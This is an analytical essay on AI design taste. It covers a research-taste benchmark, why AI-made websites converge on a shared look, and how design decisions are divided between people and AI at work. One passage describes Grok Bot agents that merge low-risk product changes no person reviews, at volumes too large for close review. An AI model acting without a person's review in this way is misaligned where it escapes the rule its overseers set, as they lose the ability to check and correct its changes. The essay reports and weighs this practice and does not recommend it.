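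A dispute in October 2026 raised the same question about a different sense of "taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure "research taste", which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that their test measured metric optimisation, or skill at raising a given number. Research taste has nothing to do with how things look or sound, so the test can't support Taylor's claim about design.

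Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, gave models eight problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments, a second AI system ran them on a single powerful chip, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. They measured taste by computing time, so a model that took 20 hours to reach a score the best human expert reached in 40 counted as having twice the expert's taste. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

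Hadfield-Menell's objection is largely right about what the test covers. Every task came with a fixed problem and a clear score to improve, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and claim to measure only the experimental part of research taste. They also found no truly new idea in the 540 model submissions they classified, but none in the human experts' submissions either.

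One of their experiments suggests that the model was doing more than optimizing a score it could see. They hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what a good answer would look like. Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, with both figures measured relative to experts who could see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, but if it's real, about half of the model's advantage depended on someone else defining success. The design equivalent would be a client who says only that the sign-up page "feels wrong" and leaves the model to work out what would feel right.

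## Whether AI makes designs look alike

In blind votes and on leaderboards, people judge designs one or two at a time. Someone who votes for an AI-made café website doesn't see the similar sites made for other cafés. Critics of AI design say that a model that has learned what most people like will give nearly everyone the same design. Researchers call this drift toward a common look "convergence".

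### From purple gradients to cream and terracotta

In 2025 the typical AI-made web page was easy to spot. According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), language models without guidance almost always produced landing pages with purple gradients on white, few animations, and text in Inter, a plain and very common typeface.

By the spring of 2026 Claude's pages had a different look. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a "house style" of cream or off-white backgrounds, headlines in serif typefaces such as Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, single words in italics, and touches of terracotta or amber. CodePen's *Chris Corner Check It B4 U Wreck It* (2026) describes immediately recognising the look on the website of an airport café in Bend, Oregon, and again on a local restaurant's. Other signs of Claude's designs were a tiny line of capitals above the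 headline, a solid button next to an outlined one, and boxes that react when the cursor passes over them. CodePen's writer thought the look was more widespread than Bootstrap, a popular kit of ready-made page parts, had ever been.

People often associate the style with Claude Design. Three days after Claude Design launched in April, *Fix Claude Design sameness with a Firecrawl brand system* (2026) complained that every project had the same fonts, animations and layouts. But the CodePen writer blamed Claude Code and Anthropic's design instructions, and Anthropic's documentation describes the style as a default of the model. Claude Design probably helped spread the style without being its source.

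The look is now so familiar that people suspect human work of being made by AI. The blogger Nick Heer apparently recognised his own taste in a New Yorker article by Kyle Chayka on the "Claude aesthetic". Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026) quotes his response: "An off-white background? Rusty orange accent colours? Well, darn."

### How a slight preference becomes a house style

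Anthropic says AI designs look alike because safe choices, which work anywhere and offend nobody, dominate the web pages that models learn from. Without direction, Claude picks from these most probable choices. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* makes a similar point about writing, where the best work is a tiny fraction of what a model reads. Dylan Field has likewise remarked that prompts alone give average results.

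Ordinary training data can explain why a model's typical page is ordinary, but not why nearly all its pages are so similar. If 40% of the café websites in the training data are dark, a model that picks in proportion to its data will make 40% of its café sites dark, and its sites will be about as varied as the real ones.

Preference training can account for the rest. Reinforcement learning rewards designs that people like, but it usually also penalises the model for drifting far from how it behaved before this training. A number called β sets the size of the penalty, so a large β holds the model close to its starting point. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, each style's share of the output follows this rule:

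$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times \exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%. The rule describes the best balance, where making slightly more of one style and slightly less of another brings no gain. That requires the reward minus β × ln(new share ÷ old share) to be the same for every style, and rearranging this condition gives the rule.

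Suppose a model starts out making 60% of its café sites light and 40% dark. Light sites earn a reward of 1.0, dark ones earn 0.8, and β is 0.1. The new share of light sites is

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{1.0/0.1}}{0.6\,e^{1.0/0.1} + 0.4\,e^{0.8/0.1}} = \frac{0.6\,e^{10}}{0.6\,e^{10} + 0.4\,e^{8}} \approx 0.92$$

The share of dark sites the model makes falls from 40% to about 8%, although people only slightly prefer light ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means that 55 people in 100 choose the light site and 45 choose the dark one.

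The result depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the split would be 65 to 35, and if it were 0.05, the split would be 99 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the rule. But *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) cites research showing that preference training can concentrate a model's output so much that the less popular options almost disappear, which is called "preference collapse".

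Quick votes record first impressions, which may add to the effect. Boussioux and colleagues also cite studies of product design, including cars, in which people liked typical designs more at first and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly.

### Loops of pictures and crowds of metaphors

The phrase "visual elevator music" comes from *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). The researchers connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, the other model described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the generator's next instruction. The team ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting sentences at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

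One run began with a prime minister poring over documents about a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Adding randomness didn't prevent this convergence. The team also paired each of four image generators with each of four describers, and all 16 pairings ended in clusters of similar images. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze said the cause was largely the training images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

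The experiment is a poor model of ordinary design work. A 50-word description leaves out most of a picture, so the generator fills in the rest with something likely, 100 times in a row, and nobody objects. Hintze and colleagues compare it to experiments in which people retell a story from memory, one person to the next, and it drifts toward what they find familiar. The 12 groups are also fairly loose, since one covers both domestic scenes and food. The result is more relevant to AI agents that revise their own designs unattended than to a café owner who asks for one page and looks at it.

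Different models can also give similar answers, at least in text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity by using software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the maximum score. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

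*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but answers to the *same* request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of these same-request pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

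One of the original study's examples was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models a nearly identical request, 81% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people today would make it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

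### Seventy-three businesses and six styles

Boussioux and colleagues' study of websites addresses the question more directly. Seventy-three graduate students each built a site for a different real business, from taco trucks to a Saudi industrial contractor. Their course recommended Lovable, a tool that builds websites through conversation, and the grading explicitly rewarded original design that avoided a generic AI look.

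Software compared screenshots of the 73 home pages and sorted 64 of them into six styles. The largest group had a banner above a grid of uniform boxes and included sites for two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. More than half of all the sites used one of two serif typefaces, Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond, for headlines, and half used Inter for the text. Knowing a site's type of business removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its style.

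The students mostly couldn't tell whether their sites looked like others. They rated the quality of their own sites at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and the ratings had no detectable relation to how unusual the sites were. In nine recorded building sessions, the students made 440 spoken judgments of the AI's work, and only 15 concerned originality. The business owners and customers who gave feedback didn't mention originality. The owners wanted correct opening hours and working links.

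The study can't show how much of the sameness came from AI, because it has no comparison group of sites designed without AI. The students also attended the same lectures and worked from the same grading criteria, and small-business sites tend to look alike anyway. The number of styles is also uncertain, since the software found from three to 12 depending on its settings.

The lack of a human comparison also weakens a study of professional tools. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, and measured how far apart the resulting pages were. Because the distances between the tools' pages fell in a narrow range, they reported convergence in appearance and layout, with more variety in colour. But a narrow range only means that the tools' pages were about equally far apart, which could be true whether they looked alike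 or very different. Judging whether the distances are small requires human designs measured on the same scale.

A test called Design Creativity Bench did include human designs. Fifteen models each met more than 90% of the criteria in their briefs, and the best beat the human reference. Yet the models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled the human ones, and varied less from brief to brief. This is the most direct support for the charge that AI makes designs look alike, but the account comes from Pipeline Mag, which labels the article as AI-generated. If it's accurate, a company can't avoid the common look just by switching models.

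### Instructions that replace one habit with another

Anthropic calls the problem "distributional convergence", and its first remedy was a few hundred words of instructions that Claude reads before designing. In them, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid the typefaces Inter and Roboto and purple gradients on white, and to choose distinctive typefaces and commit to a strong colour scheme. Anthropic reports that this kind of guidance improves results immediately, but it also warns Claude in the same instructions that it still tends to converge on new favourites, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.

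Later bans also replaced one overused typeface with another. Claude Design's instructions list Fraunces as overused, according to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, and for one test site the tool chose Instrument Serif instead. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* describes Instrument Serif on a beige background as now a cliché too. Anthropic's 2025 guidance recommended Playfair Display as an impactful choice, and by Opus 4.8 it was part of the house style.

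The sharpening formula explains why bans work badly. A model that makes 92% light sites and 8% dark ones will make only dark ones if light ones are banned. Everyone who loads the same instructions gets the same replacement, which looks fresh for a few months.

A later version of the instructions, on Skill Store 33's *Design distinctive, non-templated web UI with intentional typography and palette*, takes a better approach by telling Claude to look for ideas in the client's own subject, including its materials and vocabulary, so that a toy for girls and a dashboard for financial analysts look different. This will help less with similar clients, such as two cafés on the same street.

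Starting from a brand's own material, as Claude Design allows, is more reliable because the variety comes from outside the model. But this mainly helps companies that have already paid for a distinctive identity, and the airport café may have only a sign and a menu to start from.

### Asking for variety

Another remedy is to give the model a different starting point each time. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) uses a varied set of schemas, or structured descriptions, to guide each page. For every model tested, these pages were more diverse than pages made from a prompt alone, as measured by having a judge repeatedly pick the most unusual page from a mixed pool. In *FocusGen* (2026), simulated people with different backgrounds each guided one picture. This increased the average distance between pictures by 58% across five design tasks, and by 180% for interiors, where ordinary prompts kept producing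 modern minimalist rooms.

*FocusGen* acknowledges that more varied designs aren't necessarily better, because random pictures would also score well on this measure. More variation also doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors to ask for something original or unexpected. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

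Companies could also preserve variety during training. In the café example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would keep 35% of the sites dark. The average reward would fall only from 0.98 to 0.93, but a company competing for first place on a leaderboard has little reason to accept even a small loss. Voters who see only two pages at a time would notice the slightly less popular pages but not the extra variety.

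Designers can supply the variety themselves. Adobe Design's *Taste over haste* argues that two designers with the same brief, AI and prompts will probably get very different results, because they choose differently among its outputs. The essay doesn't test this, and Adobe sells software to designers, but the argument is plausible for experts who look at many drafts and reject most of them. It is much less plausible for the café owner, who usually sees one finished page and accepts it.

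Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, propose deliberately slowing such users down with what they call productive friction, which prompts people to question the default. Boussioux and colleagues found that their students spent 61% of the AI's generation time waiting. A tool could add friction then by asking what the site should *not* look like.

### The web was already uniform

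Defenders of AI design can fairly point out that people had made the web look alike long before language models did. Goree and colleagues (2021) analysed websites from 2003 to 2019. Imteyaz and colleagues report that the distance between the sites' layouts fell by more than 30% after 2007, largely because designers had adopted the same libraries of ready-made parts. In *The Default Is Not a Design Decision*, hipuku (2026) describes the result in business software, where one product after another has the same cards, left-hand menu, switch between monthly and yearly prices, and almost-black grey text.

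Some of this sameness is useful. People can find the sign-up button because it is where they expect it, and Shadeed, in *The web is losing its personality*, grants that uniqueness isn't always good. Without Claude, the airport café would probably have used a template that thousands of other businesses use, or had no website at all. The CodePen writer found basic errors in both Bend sites but thought the café's looked decent and that AI might be raising the standard of low-end work.

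Websites were already growing more alike before AI, but AI may have made this worse. The earlier convergence was mostly in layout and took years to spread. AI models also supply the typeface, colours, pictures and often the words, which a business using Bootstrap still had to choose for itself. And when Anthropic releases a model with new design tendencies, they can appear on many sites within weeks. It is still unclear whether websites overall are more alike now than they were in 2019, because finding out would require measuring old and new sites in the same way, which Boussioux and colleagues plan to do.

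### A hundred cafés

All of this is consistent with Benji Taylor's claim that models are picking up human taste, and may even happen because the claim is true. In the worked example, a model whose only information about a café owner is that 55% of people prefer light sites does best to offer a light one. If it does the same for a hundred owners, each gets the site they were more likely to want, but all hundred sites in the town look alike. The model could also win most of its leaderboard votes this way, since no voter sees the hundred sites together.

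But what an owner wants depends partly on what the neighbours have. Someone who would choose the light site from a pair might choose the dark one after learning that every other café in town has a light one. Preference data from isolated pairs leaves this out. A human designer with a hundred café clients would remember the last client's page and be embarrassed to sell it to the next, whereas a model normally handles each request without access to what it made for anyone else. The company that runs the tool has that information, and Boussioux and colleagues suggest showing it to users, for example by telling them that the tool has produced 4,000 similar layouts that week.

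## Who makes design decisions at work

The claim that AI now makes design decisions covers several different situations. A café owner who publishes the first page a model generates has let the model pick the typeface, colours and layout, but it is harder to say whether the model decided them. The owner may have looked at the cream background and liked it, or may have accepted it as a default without thinking about it. Some companies go further and let an agent or an automated test make a choice that nobody reviews before the public sees it.

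### The decisions behind one sign-up page

Someone first has to decide what to build, for example whether a payments service should ask new users for a date of birth. Emami (2026), in *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, surveyed 337 designers and split their work into four phases. Among people who design apps and websites, estimated AI use was 87% in the phase where they define the problem and 44% in the phase where they develop a design. But asking ChatGPT to summarise customer complaints isn't the same as letting it choose which feature to build.

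In *Grok Bot for Engineering*, SpaceXAI engineer Lingxi Li describes running a team of the company's Grok Bots, which are AI agents with their own computers and memories. Li's favourite overnight instruction to them is "Build whatever you want," with six hours to do it. But the bots were working on a product whose purpose people had already decided, and Li recommends the instruction more as an experiment than as a way to plan a product.

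The change in the past year looks largest in layout. Shane Johnson, a researcher at Figma, told the podcast AI and Design that the share of designers in the company's survey who used AI to build fully working prototypes rose from about 10% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The design school Designlab found a similar rise for wireframes and prototypes, from about 20% to 57%. These figures are higher than Emami's 44%, probably because the surveys asked different questions of different people. They also don't measure who makes the decisions, since a designer can have AI make five layouts and reject them all.

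People seem to accept defaults most readily for type and colour, judging by how often the same few typefaces appeared on the student-built sites that Boussioux and colleagues studied. According to Designlab, wording is the task designers hand over most routinely, which matters little for most button labels but a good deal for a sentence that explains a fee.

A person or a system then chooses which version ships. Simon Willison quotes a company that has automated most of this. Its assistant, Savi, files bug reports, and an agent sorts each one into a bug to fix, a complaint to leave alone, or an intentional design that needs a decision. Usually the report leads to a change that reaches the user within an hour. The company treats an hour without a release as its most severe kind of incident, which can't leave people much time to review changes. It sets design questions aside, but the sorting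 is itself a design decision, because if a user complains that the sign-up form is too long, the agent has to judge whether the length is a mistake.

Companies used software to make some design decisions long before language models. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keeps the version that more people complete. If the software automatically switches everyone to that version, a person has chosen what to measure but nobody has compared the pages.

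Accountability is the one part of a design decision that a company can't really hand over to AI, because a model can't lose its job or pay a fine. A speaker quoted in Designlab's *The State of AI in UX & Product Design* (2026) called judgment, taste and accountability "the responsibility of the designer", which is the speaker's view of how teams should work. UserTesting's *Defensible Design in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 183 designers, describes accountability for AI-influenced decisions as unclear in practice. UserTesting benefits from that finding because it sells the kind of research that would make designers more confident.

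### Faster work on a finished design

Figma ran a controlled experiment on its own AI tool, Figma Make, which builds a design from written instructions. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan a product and set its priorities. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the rest edited by hand.

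Everyone worked on the same social media app. They had to turn it dark, add a "Help and Support" item to a menu, and add a comment panel that opened with a click. For each task they saw a picture of the finished design, and a moderator stopped timing once their version matched it.

Among people who finished, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time. Most of the gain came from product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the hardest task, and their overall saving wasn't statistically significant. All four authors work for Figma, which makes the weak result for designers more believable. With 25 designers in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest saving.

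The trial measures how quickly people can carry out a finished design, so it is limited as evidence about decisions. Participants worked from a picture in which somebody at Figma had already chosen the colours, the menu item and where the comments would appear, so neither they nor the AI had much left to decide.

If AI now lets a product manager produce a decent screen without waiting for a designer, some decisions will pass from the designer to the product manager, even though AI makes none of them. In Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 900 designers, 40% said product managers and engineers were contributing more to design work, and 65% said they had taken on more product or engineering work themselves.

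### Taylor's tool for pointing at things

Benji Taylor built Agentation, a tool that divides design work between a person, who marks up a web page, and a coding agent, which then changes it. Taylor thanked Dennis Jin and Alex Vanderzon in *Agentation*, the post that introduced the tool, so it was probably a joint effort, although the copyright is in his name alone.

The user clicks on part of a page, such as a button, and types a note about it. The tool records the element's position and its label in the code, according to its documentation, *Agentation* (Taylor, 2026). The agent gets `.sidebar > button.primary`, which it can search for, instead of a description like "the blue button in the sidebar". The user can also freeze an animation to comment on a single moment. Finally, the user pastes the notes into Claude Code, Codex or another AI tool, according to Product Hunt's *Agentation*.

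Taylor used Agentation to build its own website. He described what he wanted, Claude wrote the code, and he clicked on the parts that needed work and pasted the notes back. How much Claude decides depends on the note. It has nothing to choose when told to "move this eight pixels left," but nearly everything when told to "make this calmer." Whatever Taylor didn't click on stayed as Claude had made it. Taylor is a fussy designer, so he probably approved of those parts, but a hurried user may simply not have looked at them.

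These notes closely resemble the sketches that produced the best model in Apple's experiment. Taylor presents Agentation as a way to give instructions rather than to train models. But someone who spends the day pointing out flaws for Claude to fix would notice early if Claude began to need fewer corrections.

Other developers have already automated the pointing. Tessl's *agentation*, an add-on for coding agents, includes "autonomous self-driving critique", in which an agent opens the page in a browser and writes the notes itself. The person only has to make the original request, and can review the result at the end.

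### How SpaceXAI designs its own products

On 4 February 2026, Musk's AI company, xAI, advertised for a designer to work on X and Grok, at $180,000 to $400,000 a year plus shares. In *Exceptional Designer* (2026), xAI asked for people who would "embrace new design and engineering workflows, including AI-assisted tooling" and guide decisions with research, data and "intuition". Candidates went through their portfolio, did a design exercise and met the team. SpaceXAI's *Exceptional Designer* offered the same dollar range for remote work in Spain, but that listing has since closed.

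A company that thought its models could make these design decisions would have little reason to pay $400,000 for a person's intuition. But the advertisement appeared eight months before Taylor's post, and models improved a lot in between. The advertisement also fits the view of Brandon Jacoby, X's former design lead, that AI makes good judgment more valuable.

xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), published that September, shows what SpaceXAI's designers did with their judgment. The company credits people by name for the visible parts, including Taylor for the way the bots' avatars move. For the avatars the team explored pixel art, watercolour and clay, and found that watercolour and clay had too much detail for a small icon. They tried four ways of showing a bot's computer on screen, from a floating window to a full-screen view. The more prominent they made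 it, the more users felt they should supervise the bot, so the team tucked it behind an icon that turns purple when the computer is active.

When xAI launched Grok Bot, it promised in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) that bots would "only come back when something needs your approval". This was a human decision to make other decisions less visible. Most of the time, the bot has to recognise when approval is needed.

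According to Li, the bots load a file of Li's design instructions for visual work and have another for "opinionated product decisions". An agent makes the change and takes screenshots, which a bot compares with the request. A separate automated review follows. If confidence is high and a mistake could do little damage, the software merges the change into the product without Li seeing it. Li reviews everything else, usually in the morning, and says the visuals "hit my sweet spot".

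At least one engineer at Musk's company lets agents make some product changes that no person reviews. Li doesn't say how many of those changes affect what users see, and a slightly wrong colour might count as low-risk. Li was also promoting Grok Bot. Li mentions holding postmortems for incidents such as a change that "wasn't examined carefully".

The volume of code changes makes close review unlikely. One of Li's colleagues shipped more than 2,000 in a month, or about 67 a day. Someone reviewing them eight hours a day, weekends included, would have about seven minutes for each.

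Less is known about AI's part in the redesign of X. In June 2026 Taylor announced simpler notifications, with a larger account picture, a smaller "like" icon and a translucent black background instead of light blue. Roboin's *X updates its in-app notification design with a simpler, more readable style* (2026) quotes the announcement. Taylor said the changes were for readability and consistency, and didn't mention AI. Another X designer said he had just shipped his first code on iOS. An AI tool may well have helped him, but he could also have learned to write the code himself.

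Nikita Bier, who was leaving as X's head of product, said that X had rebuilt almost every aspect of the service in his year there, according to The Verge's *X product chief Nikita Bier is leaving after one year*. Vivek (2026) reported in *X finally rebuilt its neglected Android app* that the new Android app took nearly all of that year. By Li's account, two colleagues laid the foundations of Grok Bot in four weeks, but replacing an app that people already depend on is harder than starting one. Neither timescale shows who chose the designs.

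### Whether designers trust the results

In Designer Fund's survey, 91% of designers used AI for design tasks every week, up from 54% a year earlier, and their most common complaint was unreliable output. Unreliable output was also the main barrier in Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, a survey of 521 people who design or research how products work for their users, and 54% of them named it. They used AI most for desk work such as writing code, and least for work that involved users.

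Figma's own survey of 906 designers had more positive results. According to Qt's *Will AI Replace UX Designers?*, 91% said AI tools improve their designs and 89% said they work faster. Figma sells such tools, and its randomised trial found no clear overall time saving for designers, so the 89% may partly reflect how fast the work feels. Unreliable tools could still improve designs, as the 91% reported, because designers can discard the bad drafts and use the good ones.

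According to Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* (2026), 80% of designers in the survey behind Designer Fund's report said human judgment remained essential. Designers have an obvious interest in believing this, so their behavior may be better evidence. Designer Fund and Foundation Capital's *Craft* (2026) reports that half of them had put AI-written code into a live product, including 68% of those at early-stage companies.

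UX Tools (2026) asked designers how much of their building time they spent on "vibe coding", which it defined as using AI to generate working code they may not fully understand. For 43.8%, it was more than half. Some of this code contains choices that designers can't see. A designer can judge the look of a sign-up page from the screen, but may not notice that the code gives a blind user's screen reader no name for the button. The page then ships without the name, although nobody decided to leave it out.

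Faster prototyping could make this worse. Andrew Hogan of Figma, a co-author of the trial, told AI and Design that a prototype that once took weeks now takes a day, while agreeing on one of "a hundred directions" takes weeks. A team can hire people to choose, but it's cheaper to accept the first good option or choose based on a test.

The use of AI at work also varies too much for SpaceXAI to represent every organisation. Nielsen Norman Group found that 85% of respondents at start-ups used AI agents, compared with 36% at nonprofits and educational organisations. Clearleft's *Where are you on the AI adoption spectrum?* reports that attendees of a London design conference who worked in heavily regulated organisations were often still running early pilots, though one insurer was rebuilding its core product work around AI.

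### What job cuts can show

Smashing Magazine's *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (2026) predicts that there will be fewer designers and that those who remain will have more direct influence over products. It argues that many design jobs grew up around slow production and handoffs between specialists, which AI reduces. Companies should also eventually need fewer designers if AI were taking over design decisions, but in this forecast people continue to make those decisions.

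*Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (Foley, 2026) covers a report in which D&AD, the British design and advertising body, found that the industry is cutting things AI can't replace. If that's right, a cut shows that a manager expected AI to do the work or wanted to save money, but it doesn't show that AI can do the work.

In Nielsen Norman Group's survey, 65% of respondents expected their roles to stay important or grow, though designers and researchers felt less secure than product managers. Surveys like this mostly reach people who still have jobs, so they can easily miss those who lost theirs.

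Even an official count of design jobs couldn't show by itself whether AI caused job losses, because employers also cut designers when sales fall, borrowing gets expensive or companies merge. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing similar firms that adopted it at different times. The time savings measured so far wouldn't justify deep cuts. If designers spend 40% of their week producing screens and AI cuts that time by 20%, it frees 8% of their week. For a team of ten, that is less than one person's time.

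### Two readings of the same page

A model might propose the familiar cream background and serif headline for a company's sign-up page. A product manager glances at the page and approves it, and customers use it without complaint. Musk's supporters can say that the model made a design decision and made it well. Clients leave choices to human designers in the same way, and few could explain why they accepted a typeface. His critics can say that nobody decided anything, and that pages like this are what people mean by slop. Both sides agree on the facts, including that the product manager didn't think about the typeface.

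A company could narrow the disagreement with an experiment that gave half its product managers a light page to start from and the other half a dark one. If 95% of each group kept the page they were given, the default would be determining their choices, and their approval would be weak evidence of the model's taste. If most of those with the dark page switched to light and the others kept theirs, people would be using their own judgment, and a model that offered light first would have predicted their preference.

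When agents merge changes that no person has seen, the argument is about who gets the credit. Supporters can point to Li's bots, which picked a design, checked it and shipped it while Li slept. Critics can reply that the taste was Li's, because Li wrote the design instructions and set the rule for merging. Both sides have reason to switch positions when something goes wrong. A critic who credited Li with every good screen would also have to hold Li responsible for the bad ones, and a company that praised its agent's judgment in a launch post would find it awkward to blame the agent for a hidden fee.

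SpaceXAI could test the quality of the unreviewed choices by mixing a sample of them with changes that people had approved and asking its designers which they would reverse. If the designers chose to reverse both kinds equally often, the work allowed through under Li's rule would be as good as what people approve. Li would still control the rule and could change it at any time.
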